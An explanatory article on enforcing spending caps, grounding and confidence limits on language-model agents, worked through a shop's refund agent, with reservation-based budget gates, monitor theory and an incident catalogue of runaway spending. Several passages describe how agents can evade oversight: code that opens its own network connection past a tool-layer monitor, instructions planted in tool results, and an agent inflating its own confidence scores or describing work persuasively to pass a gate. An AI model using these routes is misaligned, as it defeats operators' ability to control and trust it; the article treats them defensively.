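# Enforcing cost, grounding and confidence constraints on language-model agents

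## What the three constraints ask for and where they can be enforced

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out through a tool such as a database query or a payment service, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Organisations that give these agents real work want limits on them, most often on cost, grounding and confidence. A cost constraint caps what the agent may spend on a task. A grounding constraint lets it state only what an identified source supports. A confidence constraint lets it act without a person only when its chance of being right reaches a stated level.

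An online shop might give its refund requests to an agent. The agent may spend up to $1.00 on computing per case and pay out up to $200. Any reason it gives a customer must come from the shop's written refund policy. It may decide alone only if it is at least 95% confident; otherwise, it must escalate the case to an employee. If a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order, opens the policy, reads the clause on damaged goods, checks the delivery record, and proposes a payment and a message. Each step costs money, and later steps cost more than earlier ones.

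### The agent loop and its bill

Codex CLI is a typical case. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) introduces it as OpenAI's software agent for a user's own machine. In InfoQ's (2026) account of its loop, the software sends a prompt to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the prompt back. The loop ends when the model produces a final message for the user. In this design the prompt serves as the agent's memory, so anything the model needs to know at step 20 has to be in the prompt at that step.

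Providers charge by the token, which is usually a piece of a word, though *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) describes it as a word or a character. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts an average web page of 10 kilobytes at about 2,500 tokens, or roughly four characters per token. Input and output have separate prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Tool results count as input, and they count again each time the software resends them.

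That resending makes the bill grow with the square of the number of steps. Let the first prompt hold P tokens (instructions, tool descriptions, the customer's message) and let each step add T tokens to the history. Call number k then sends P + (k−1)·T tokens. Adding this up over N calls gives

total input = N·P + N(N−1)/2 · T

With a 2,000-token start, 3,000 tokens per tool result and 20 calls, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 190 × 3,000 = 570,000. The total is 610,000 billed input tokens, although the history is only 59,000 tokens long at the last call. At Sonnet 5.5's price, this input costs $1.22, which alone exceeds the refund agent's budget.

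| Calls | Input tokens | Input cost, no caching | Input cost, every reread cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | $0.08 | $0.04 |
| 10 | 155,000 | $0.31 | $0.09 |
| 20 | 610,000 | $1.22 | $0.20 |
| 40 | 2,420,000 | $4.84 | $0.53 |

The last column accounts for prompt caching, in which the provider keeps the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less for reading it again. On Sonnet 5.5, a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price when it enters the cache and a twentieth of the normal price each time it is reread. The total cost still has a square term, but a much smaller one. The cheaper kind of cache entry lasts five minutes, so a slow tool or a wait for an employee can reduce the saving.

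*Green SARC* (2026) proves the same formula for agent loops that resend their full history. In its benchmark, limiting the context passed along to 360 tokens made a 40-step run 4.7 times cheaper. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) explains that if the software holds the prompt to a fixed size W, n turns use n·W tokens, so the total grows linearly. The square law applies only to software that resends its full history, and not all software does. When *Green SARC* replayed 8,902 real chat conversations, the cumulative token count grew more slowly as the conversations went on.

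The formula also assumes that T is constant, which may not hold for the refund agent. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research PDF takes about 125,000 tokens. If a customer attaches one, every later call that rereads it at full price costs $0.25 more, so a limit on the number of steps is a poor substitute for a limit on dollars.

### Instructions and enforcement points

The easiest way to impose any of the three rules is to write it in the prompt, as "spend no more than a dollar", "cite the policy" or "ask a person when unsure". The model receives the instruction as text, next to the customer's message and the tool results, and nothing forces its output to comply. Some of the surrounding text may be hostile. The threat model in *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, includes an attacker who plants instructions in documents or tool results to influence which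 calls the agent makes.

How well a prompt enforces a constraint depends on the model. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks where each step looks permissible but the steps together break a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every class of violation they tried, while an agent built on an open-weights model shared more than the user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs. They write that the Claude agent "is safe because the model behaves, not because a monitor caught anything". This safety is real, but the shop did not build it and may lose it when it next changes models.

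The alternative is an enforcement point, a place in the software that every call or action must pass through and where the software can refuse it. A gate is a check at such a point that allows or blocks an answer or action. Security researchers have long called this arrangement a reference monitor, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) moves it from the operating system to the point where an agent calls its tools. The refund agent needs at least three enforcement points. One is in the code that sends prompts to the model, where the computing costs arise. Another is on the channel to the customer, where the agent gives its reasons, and a third is in front of the payment service.

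The model must not be able to alter the gate. In *Agenra*, the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) go further in *Bounded Loops*. Their gate sits in files that the agent cannot write, and it never reads the agent's account of its own work, so the agent cannot pass by describing that work persuasively. Validation steps are commonly kept in the same codebase as the work, but they regard this as only a convention, since one change could alter both the work and the test. A limit in a configuration file can also go unenforced. When they applied their method to their own paper, they found six instances of a bound that was declared in a readable place but that no code enforced.

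Even an unalterable gate fails if actions can bypass it. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for agents, starts from the observation that a check at the tool-calling layer covers only the actions an agent declares. An agent with permission to run code can write a program that opens its own network connection, without ever making a tool call named "send". *Kairos* therefore isolates the agent and puts its monitor on the only channels in and out. For the shop, the likely gap is a search tool that itself calls a language model under a different account, so the cost never reaches the budget counter.

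The gate also needs the information that its rule depends on. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent did not measurably reduce the 22 failures, while one that tracked how permissions combined over the run eliminated them. The refund agent's cost gate needs prices and token counts, and its grounding gate needs the policy text currently in force. A gate that applies its rule correctly will not catch errors in that information. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking addresses up.

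Finally, an action has to be allowed or refused before it takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system and evaluates each one before the system executes it, so a denied operation never happens and the agent can continue its task. Spending controls often act too late. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns and observes that typical software alarms fire after the agent has already paid for the call. Refusing in time is harder for model calls than for refunds because nobody knows a call's exact price until the model has finished writing. The usual solution is a reservation, which sets aside the highest possible cost before the call.

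### What a monitor can decide from one run

Good placement does not make every rule enforceable. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a mechanism can achieve if it watches a program run and stops it before a violation. Such a monitor observes one execution, up to the present step. It has no access to the future or to the other executions that the program might have produced. Schneider derived three conditions on the rules it can enforce:

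- The rule must judge each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties, and informally they require that some bad thing never happens. A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them, because it must also be able to stop the bad thing. Schneider's example is a limit on waiting time. A monitor can halt a program but cannot stop time, so it can enforce a maximum number of steps but not a maximum number of seconds. A monitor also cannot make a program do useful work. For example, a gate can stop the refund agent from paying a claim it should reject, but cannot make it pay one that is due.

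A spending cap fits the conditions well. The bad event is the first call that takes the total past $1.00. It occurs within a single run, and later savings can't undo it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's analysis to agents whose actions are irreversible and uses a cumulative payment cap as a main example. The gate needs only one counter, for the amount spent. Before each transfer of amount v, it checks whether spent + v ≤ c, where c is the cap. The shop's $200 limit works the same way. For computing costs, the only uncertain term is v.

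Grounding is also a property of a single run, since the message and the policy text are both available when the agent is about to send. The difficulty is in testing whether the policy supports the message. A program can check whether a quoted sentence occurs in the policy by comparing characters, but deciding whether a clause on goods "damaged in transit" supports a refund for a kettle that cracked at first use requires interpreting the clause. Ray's enforcement theorem takes the answers to such questions as given, and his own example, whether an email contains personal data, needs a judge that can make mistakes. With such a judge, the gate enforces the rule "the judge approved this message", and how closely that rule matches grounding depends on the judge's accuracy.

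Schneider notes that when a monitor cannot enforce a rule exactly, it can enforce a stricter one that also forbids some harmless runs. The shop could permit only messages that consist entirely of quoted clauses. This would keep invented policy text from reaching a customer, but it would also block correct paraphrases, and a genuine clause could still be the wrong one for the case.

The confidence rule fails the first condition. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) studied rules that apply to a whole set of runs rather than to each run separately. One of their examples is a service agreement that requires the mean response time over all executions to stay below one second. Whether one slow response is tolerable depends on all the others. They do not discuss confidence scores, but a 95% rule has the same form. Suppose the agent approves the kettle refund with a score of 0.97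 and is wrong. That error does not show that the rule was broken, because a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong in three of every hundred such cases. Calibration is the agreement between scores and the share of cases that turn out right, so it is defined only over a set of cases.

A gate can refuse every confidence score below 0.95 without error, but it cannot establish from the run that decisions scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time. An agent that attaches 0.99 to every decision always passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this kind of defect self-attestation, in which the criterion is strict but the party being judged supplies the value.

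Pandey and colleagues prove a related limit for a privacy rule. A scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. A leak shows only when two runs with the same free slots but different hidden reasons produce different offers. Because each run is acceptable on its own, a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm can't catch this kind of leak. Comparing runs helps, but it gives only statistical evidence because the agent's behaviour is partly random. Extending this result to calibration is an inference, though a small one, because both rules concern patterns across runs.

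The shop can and should treat its whole history as one long run and keep a tally. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a bounded error rate over a rolling window needs a monitor that can aggregate numbers, which simple yes-or-no rules about sequences of events cannot express. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) builds similar monitors for the fairness of automated decisions, and they return estimates with error bounds. For refunds, the tally has two weaknesses. The shop learns which decisions were wrong only from later complaints and audits, after the money has gone. A short record is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that is right 90% of the time still has about a one-in-eight chance of getting 20 cases in a row right.

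Ray's experiments indicate how much data a guarantee needs. He used half of 35 malicious examples at a time to set thresholds for 23 model judges, so that each would miss at most a given share of malicious instructions. At a permitted miss rate of 5%, the resulting thresholds made all 23 judges block everything. The method needs at least 19 examples to certify that rate, even for a judge that misses none of them, and each half contained only 17 or 18.

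## Capping what one agent run can spend

To keep a run under its cap, the software reserves part of the budget before each model call, then replaces the reserved amount with the call's actual cost.

### Reserve, call and settle

For each model call, the enforcement point does the following:

1. It bounds the input. The prompt already exists, so the software can count its tokens or estimate them from above.
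2. It adds the output limit, a maximum number of output tokens that the request passes to the provider.
3. It multiplies both by their prices. The reservation is input bound × input price + output limit × output price.
4. It compares the reservation with what is left of the budget. If the reservation is larger, it refuses the call, and the provider never receives it. Otherwise it deducts the reservation and sends the call.
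5. When the response arrives, it works out the actual charge from the provider's usage report and puts the difference back.

Suppose a customer attaches a long document to a refund request, so every call sends about 67,500 tokens. Suppose also that the prompt stays the same length throughout and caching is off. The software estimates the input at no more than 80,000 tokens and limits the output to 2,000, so at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices it reserves $0.16 + $0.02 = $0.18. The model then reads 67,500 tokens and writes 1,500, which costs $0.135 + $0.015 = $0.15.

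| Call | Left before the call | Reservation | Charge | Spent after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| 2 | $0.85 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| 3 | $0.70 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.45 |
| 4 | $0.55 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| 5 | $0.40 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.75 |
| 6 | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.15 | $0.90 |
| 7 | $0.10 | $0.18, refused | none | $0.90 |

The gate blocks the seventh call because $0.18 is more than the $0.10 left. A gate that checks the total only after each call would have allowed it, since $0.90 is below $1.00, and the case would have ended at $1.05. The five-cent overshoot is small, but an after-call check always allows the call that exceeds the limit, and when the software resends the full history, that call is also the most expensive.

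When the planned call does not fit the budget, the shop can sometimes make it fit by lowering the output limit. To find the largest limit the budget allows, it subtracts the highest possible input cost from the money left and divides the result by the output price. This would not work for the seventh call, whose input alone could cost $0.16. With a 10,000-token prompt, though, the ten cents left would cover two cents of input and 8,000 tokens of output. Microsoft's TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agent runs, has a policy of this kind. When the next call's worst-case cost would exceed the budget, it lowers the output limit or else halts the run. A very low limit can waste money, because the model may stop in the middle of an answer and leave the shop paying for output it cannot use.

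Failed calls also need a rule, because if a connection drops, the software may not know whether the provider billed for the work. Khan's implementation counts the full amount reserved for a failed call as spent, so recorded spending can be higher than actual spending but never lower.

### The conditions under which the cap holds

Khan states the guarantee as a proposition. Let B be the cap, cᵢ the true cost of call i, and rᵢ the amount that stays deducted for that call after any refund. Then

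Σ cᵢ ≤ Σ rᵢ ≤ B

The right-hand inequality comes from the gate, which never deducts more than is left. The left-hand one requires that each call cost no more than the account records for it, and this depends on four assumptions about the outside world:

- The estimate of input tokens is at least the number the provider bills.
- The provider bills no more output tokens than the limit in the request.
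- The usage report is at least as high as the actual bill.
- Prices stay the same during the run.

A fifth assumption, that the amounts fit into the computer's number format, is a technicality. Khan fairly describes the proof as "integer bookkeeping". The subtraction can hardly go wrong, so the strength of the cap depends almost entirely on the other four assumptions.

Khan bases the token estimate on the request's length in bytes. Text cannot contain more tokens than bytes, so the estimate is never too low for the text alone. But providers can add their own text, for example when they expand the descriptions of the agent's tools. On Anthropic's models, the basic estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 for deeply nested tool descriptions, so Khan doubles it there. The doubled estimate was never too low in 243 further test cases. Because this margin is based on measurement, a provider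 can invalidate it without notice by changing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

The second assumption can fail for models that reason at length before they answer. Providers bill for the hidden reasoning tokens, and according to Khan the output limit does not cap them. A model can use 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones. In the refund case, 20 times as many would mean 30,000 hidden tokens costing $0.30, so a call with $0.18 reserved would cost $0.45. If this happened on the sixth call, the case would cost $1.20 in total.

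The remedy depends on the provider's interface. If the output limit counts both hidden and visible tokens, the assumption holds again, but the shop has to set a higher limit and reserve more. If the limit excludes hidden tokens, Khan recommends first using the provider's separate control over reasoning and adding the amount it permits to each reservation. A limit of 8,000 reasoning tokens would add $0.08 per call at Sonnet 5.5's output price. Most calls use far less than the limit, so these reservations are usually much larger than the actual cost. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on workloads with extended reasoning.

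The third assumption matters because, when a usage report is too low, the gate refunds money that the provider has charged, and its own account does not show the error. Khan cites four bug reports from one agent library about missing or wrong usage figures, and notes that a client which cancels a response partway may never receive the final count. In a simulation with a $0.02 cap, none of 1,000 sessions overspent when usage reports were accurate. When the provider reported half of the real usage, 666 sessions overspent, and mean spending across all sessions in that condition was 14% over the cap. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, on average by 138%. Correcting the account against the true bill after every third call reduced these figures to 593 sessions and 23%.

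The shop can also avoid relying on the usage reports by never refunding anything. In the worked example, five reservations of $0.18 use up $0.90, and the gate blocks the sixth call. The agent loses one call out of six, which may be acceptable when the reservations are as tight as these.

### What over-reservation costs

Reserving more than a call costs cannot cause an overspend, but it makes the gate block calls that would have fit under the cap. In the table, only the reservation varies, while the cap stays at $1.00 and the actual charge at $0.15 per call.

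| Reservation as a multiple of the charge | Reservation | Calls allowed | Spent when the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $0.18 | 6 | $0.90 |
| 2.1 | $0.32 | 5 | $0.75 |
| 4 | $0.60 | 3 | $0.45 |
| 6 | $0.90 | 1 | $0.15 |

Khan's default estimator falls in the lower half of this table, with reservations of 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 recorded calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very large reservations raises the mean. An adaptive version of the estimator lowers the median to about 2.1 without slowing the calls. Asking the provider to count the tokens brings reservations down to 1.0 to 1.1 times the cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. An extra second per call hardly matters for a refund agent that answers by email, but it might for one that chats with a waiting customer.

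In a small deployment, Khan added the reservation scheme to Rig, an existing agent framework, and gave it 40 tasks with a shared cap of $0.05. The gate served 22 tasks and refused 18, at a total cost of $0.0404. Without a cap, the workload would have cost about $0.073. The reservations averaged 5.6 times the actual cost, and about a fifth of the budget went unused.

Reserving a given multiple of the actual charge wastes less of the cap when each call is small relative to it, because the money left over at a refusal is always less than one reservation. A sound reservation has to assume the highest input price that could apply. With prompt caching, that is the price for writing to the cache, 1.25 times the normal input price, which raises the reservation in the example to $0.22. A call that rereads 64,500 tokens from the cache, adds 3,000 new ones and writes 1,500 tokens of output costs about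 $0.03. The reservation is more than seven times the charge, but 27 such calls still fit under the $1 cap before the gate refuses one.

The problem is worst with very small budgets. If the cap is lower than a single reservation, the agent can never make a call, however cheap the task would have been. Reservations also leave money idle in a prepaid account. An operator who wants the balance to cover every reservation, as Khan assumes, would set aside $3,000 for a day of 1,000 runs that cost $0.50 each on average.

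### Step limits and after-call checks under test

Many agent frameworks can limit the number of steps, and developers often use that limit as a stand-in for a spending cap. Khan compared step limits with dollar checks under a $0.02 cap on Claude Sonnet 4, using a task that reproduces a reported failure in which an agent keeps retrying. Three of the controls were step limits in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. Two others added up dollars after each call, one inside LangGraph and one in LiteLLM, a proxy that relays requests to model providers. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while the gate that reserved budget before each call exceeded it in none of 30.

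These counts are less decisive than they look because Khan ran the test at temperature zero. That setting removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the 30 runs of each system were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation. Better evidence for the reservation scheme comes from a separate set of 160 runs at four temperatures, in which the gate never let spending exceed the cap and never refused a call it should have allowed.

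A second test on the same task used a cap of $0.0054 and three cheaper models, with ten runs for each combination. The figures show average spending as a share of the cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run completed |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
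| LiteLLM, check after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

With a limit of five iterations, CrewAI stayed under the cap with one model and spent almost 14 times the cap with another. The dollar cost of a fixed number of steps depends on the price and length of each step, and both change with the model. With Llama, malformed tool calls made CrewAI fail before it reached the fifth iteration, so the limit had no effect. The after-call check did better because it can overshoot by at most one call, but the cap was so small that one call took spending to 168% of it.

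In the bottom row, a figure of 0% means that the gate refused the first call and the agent did nothing. This stays within the cap but is useless to a customer waiting for an answer, so a cap has to be large enough for the job.

Khan also ran a simplified version of the scheme, which still reserved budget before each call but used a cruder token estimate. It spent 168% of the cap on Claude and 153% on Llama. A four-line Python counter with the good estimate did as well on a single agent as the full implementation in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects programs that spend the same budget twice. For one agent, the outcome depends on the timing of the check and the quality of the estimate, not on the programming language. Rust has an advantage when several agents draw on one budget at the same time.

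### Working out the worst case before the run

A gate with reservations stops a run in time, but it does not tell the shop beforehand how much work a run might involve. Bhardwaj and colleagues derive such a figure for work that consists of several stages. In their scheme, each stage has a worker, a gate and a maximum number of attempts. One attempt is one run of the worker followed by one check. If a stage uses up its attempts without passing, the software may order a repair, which sends the work back to an earlier stage and restores the attempts of that stage and everything after it. With mᵥ attempts allowed at stage v and at most R repairs in the whole run,

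total attempts ≤ (R + 1) · Σ mᵥ

The refund work might have three stages: find the order, decide under the policy, and write the message. With five attempts allowed per stage, one pass through the stages takes at most 15 attempts. Two permitted repairs allow at most three passes, so the run makes at most 45 attempts. Every number in the formula is in the configuration file, so the shop can calculate this limit before it runs anything. The limit is deliberately generous because it assumes each repair repeats all three stages. If both repairs go back only to the second stage, the true maximum is 15 + 10 + 10 = 35.

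The limit on repairs has to apply to the whole run. If each stage had its own limit, and its repair count reset along with its attempts, two stages could send work back to each other forever without either reaching its limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use a single counter that no repair resets. They read it from the run's stored log instead of from memory, so that a crash and restart does not set it back to zero.

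This bound limits the number of attempts, but each attempt can contain many model calls, so the cost has to be calculated separately. If one attempt in the refund example may make four calls, with $0.18 reserved for each, then 45 attempts could cost up to $32.40. The shop can use the formula to see that its settings permit a run costing about 32 times the budget, but it still needs the gate that stops the run at $1.00.

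A second rule in the same scheme ends a run after a set number of consecutive attempts that change nothing, which often stops a hopeless run much earlier. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it with a limit of ten attempts overall and three in a row without change. A worker that was stuck from the start stopped after three attempts, and one that did useful work in its first four attempts stopped after seven, as their formula predicted. The worker in these tests was a simple deterministic program. Progress is harder to define for a real agent, because it can change its files on every attempt without getting closer to a solution.

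Their time limit shows why a bound must also apply inside an attempt. Early versions of their software compared the elapsed time with the limit only between attempts, so a single attempt at a task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds. A dollar cap checked only after each call has the same flaw. Nobody noticed that most of the time limits were unworkable until the software enforced them properly. Of 69 sample tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, but a real agent's median attempt took 48 seconds. A team that sets a dollar cap should first record what its ordinary cases cost and check the cap against the expensive ones.

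### Keeping something back for a handoff

When the gate refuses the seventh call in the refund example, the run has spent $0.90 and the employee who takes over sees an unfinished case. The agent may have found the order and the right clause, but unless it has written them down, the employee has to start again. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this loss repeats. If each new run begins from the same state with the same budget, a task that needs more than one budget will never finish.

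The software reserves part of each run's spending limit for a written handoff. If the limit is W and the reserve is r, work must stop at W − r, so the total, including the handoff, stays within W. The reserve must be less than half of the limit. The developers rejected the alternative of allowing one more call after the limit for a summary, because the actual cap would then include the cost of that summary, which nobody could read from the configuration. If the handoff fails or produces nothing, the run still ends in the same recorded state. The emergency stop halts the run immediately with no handoff, on the assumption that an operator who uses it wants no further spending.

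Their reserve is in seconds of running time, but the same arithmetic works for dollars. The reserve must cover one full reservation, because an agent that summarises its work usually rereads its whole history. If the shop keeps back $0.18, the gate allows ordinary calls only up to a total of $0.82. Five calls fit, for $0.75. The gate blocks a sixth ordinary call, and the $0.15 it would have cost pays for a handoff note instead. The case still ends at $0.90, and the employee receives the order number, the delivery record and the clause that the agent had in its context. The handoff costs less if the agent keeps short notes as it works, because the last call can then send those instead of the long document.

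The time limit has one exception, which the shop should copy with care. The software never interrupts a gate during a check, because a partial check gives no verdict. The total time can therefore exceed W by the length of one check, which in the published configuration may be as long as W itself. If the refund agent's grounding gate also uses a paid model, its calls need reservations too, or the $1.00 will not include their cost.

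### Steering a run before halting it

Microsoft designed TokenOps to halt a run only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the operator was trying to prevent. The system wraps the model client, so every call passes through it. It can steer a run by changing the next call so that the run costs less to continue, or halt it by refusing all further calls until an operator resumes the run. Fixed rules, not a model, choose between the two.

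Each TokenOps rule addresses a different cause of cost. When a run has spent about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and shortens the prompt, once per run. When the agent keeps repeating the same action with the same result, TokenOps inserts a correction into the prompt and halts the run if this does not help. If a tool returns an oversized result, TokenOps stores it and gives the model a reference, which would keep a customer's long attachment from adding to the cost of every later call. A limit on total spending serves as a backstop to these rules.

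In a test Microsoft describes, a research agent keeps searching because its web results have the text cut off and the prices hidden. When spending nears 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches the model and adds an instruction to answer from what the agent already has. It then limits the output of the next call and finally halts the run at the cap. In the refund example, the 80% rule would take effect after the sixth call. With a model at half the price, the seventh call would need a reservation of $0.09, which would fit into the remaining $0.10.

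In 27 trials with the agent systems browser-use and MetaGPT, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished under the cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no cost control, so the trials do not show how much of the improvement came from steering. A plain hard cap might have produced much of the saving, though probably with fewer finished runs. A finished run can also give a wrong answer, and Microsoft states that a cost cap does not check whether the money bought a correct one.

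Amazon Web Services' *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* also recommends setting budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, and gradually throttling agents instead of shutting them down. But throttling limits only the rate of spending, so a slow run can still spend any amount if it lasts long enough. Microsoft similarly notes that sending easy work to cheaper models lowers the expected bill but doesn't limit the worst case. Both methods therefore need a hard cap on total spending.

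TokenOps also involves a choice between speed and strictness. Within one process, reading the amount spent takes almost no time. When a run spans several processes, a strict check has to read a shared store over the network before each call. By default, TokenOps reads a local copy instead and corrects the shared total just after the call. The gate may therefore briefly use an outdated total, so a team that needs the $1.00 cap to hold exactly should choose the strict setting.

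### Limits on the whole account

Model providers and cloud companies offer their own spending limits for an account or project. The shop's software cannot bypass them, because the provider refuses the request on its own servers. Khan therefore considers them stronger than any check on the customer's side and recommends them as an outer layer of protection. What happens when spending reaches the limit varies, and customers can't tell from the word "budget" on a settings page.

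OpenAI offers both alerts and hard limits. According to its *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification but lets requests continue, whereas a hard limit makes the affected requests fail. Hard limits are monthly and can cover an organisation or a project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists a separate error for a limit on a single API key, the credential a program uses to make requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes monthly limits for an organisation and for a workspace, which is a subdivision of an organisation. When usage reaches either limit, requests fail with a message showing when access resumes.

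The large cloud platforms added spending caps later. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, reports that in July 2026 Google Cloud introduced Spend Caps, which set a monthly cap on chosen services within a project. AWS announced spend limits on 16 September 2026, at first available only to a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month.

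| Control | Scope | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Organisation or project, monthly | Sends a notification, requests continue |
| OpenAI hard limit | Organisation, project or API key, monthly | Requests fail with error 429 |
| Anthropic spend limit | Organisation or workspace, monthly | Requests fail with error 400 |
| Google Cloud Spend Caps | Chosen services in a project, monthly | Caps spending on those services |
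| AWS spend limit | Project, monthly | Pauses the project for that month |

OpenAI uses error code 429 for spending limits and also for rate limits, which restrict how many requests or tokens a customer may send in a given time. Agent software commonly waits and retries after a 429. That works for a rate limit, but OpenAI warns that retrying does not help with a spending error. The shop's software has to read the more specific code in the message, or the agent will keep retrying until someone raises the limit or the month ends.

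A provider can also change what a limit does. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new project cap at OpenAI whose settings page said that requests above it "will be rejected". A later thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes documentation under which a project budget was only a soft threshold and requests continued past it. In another, *Pricing page*, a user complains that OpenAI's pricing page still described a cut-off that no longer existed. OpenAI's present hard limits restore the cut-off. A shop that depends on such a limit should set it to a few dollars in a test project and check whether requests fail.

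Such a test also shows the delay before a limit takes effect. OpenAI warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit. Billing records are slower still. According to AWS, monitoring the agents themselves should catch a runaway loop within minutes, while billing data reveal it days later. A refund case is over long before then, so the correction after every third call in Khan's simulation requires a source of true charges much faster than an ordinary bill, and few shops will have one.

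Willison argues that every service that charges by use should have hard spending caps by default, with a clearly marked box that lets customers remove them. A warning email at midnight does not help someone who is asleep while an agent spends thousands of dollars. He expects that most businesses would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, even though they do not want their service to fail over a budget setting.

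For the refund agent, the objection has some force if the account limit is the only one. Suppose the shop handles 3,000 cases a month at an average of $0.30 each and sets a monthly limit of $1,200. One runaway case could use up the remaining budget overnight, and every other customer would then wait for an employee until someone raised the limit. The account limit cannot prevent this because it applies only to total spending. With a working cap of $1.00 per case, 3,000 cases can cost at most $3,000. If the shop sets the account limit at $3,000, ordinary business at that volume will never reach it, so reaching it is a sign that some calls are getting past the gate.

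## Why agent runs exceed their budgets

A run may reach its cap because the case needed the money, or because the agent kept spending after it had stopped making progress. Users report such runaway agents on GitHub, where open-source projects publish code and collect bug reports. Khan built a catalogue from these reports and used it to design the reservation scheme.

### The incident catalogue

The catalogue covers 21 projects from 2023 to April 2026. It lists 63 confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun, and 47 supporting entries. In 28 of the supporting entries, a project's maintainers admit that a budget control is missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 combine a request with a partial report of an overrun.

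Khan chose GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway spending. Khan then searched their bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". A report qualified if it gave a loss or a multiplied token count, described a specific mechanism, or showed that a maintainer had acknowledged the problem.

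A second person then labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment on the problem, or a feature request, without seeing the first rater's choices. The two raters chose the same label 89.4% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Khan reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.837 out of a maximum of 1, which is high.

That figure supports the four labels, which class 82 of the 110 entries as bug reports. It does not directly support the narrower count of 63 confirmed incidents, which is a separate editorial judgement. The counts by mechanism are rough because the raters agreed much less on what caused each overrun (kappa 0.44) and many incidents have more than one cause. In one, the software ignored a user's setting to turn off retries after a timeout, so the incident is both a retry loop and a dropped setting.

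| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs the operator cannot see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken caps | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

The catalogue shows that overruns recur in software written by separate teams. We can't use it to estimate how often they happen, because Khan picked projects partly for having reports of overruns, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. It also omits closed products. The number of entries doubled from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the use of agents also grew, so the increase is not evidence that agents became more wasteful.

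To check the selection, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without requiring any sign of budget trouble and found qualifying reports in 12 of them (60%). The search terms alone therefore probably didn't create the pattern. This check is weaker than the main catalogue because a single rater did all the coding, often from only the title and first comment. The 60% is a share of projects and doesn't measure the share of runs that overspend.

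### How the overruns happen

Retrying makes sense when a fault is temporary, such as a dropped connection. When the same input will always fail, retrying only adds cost, and each attempt leaves another error message in the history that the agent has to resend with the next call. Agents can also get stuck repeating their own maintenance tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts its history when it gets too long, replacing it with a summary. Khan records a compaction loop that cost one user $235 in four days. Another report of the same fault refers to at least ten similar reports filed between August and December 2025.

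A run can also become expensive without repeating anything, because its context grows. The agent framework Mastra uses a separate model call, the observer, to process the record of the run; this call does not work on the customer's task. During runs with many tool calls, a single observer call used up to 2 million tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price, that is $4, four times the refund agent's budget.

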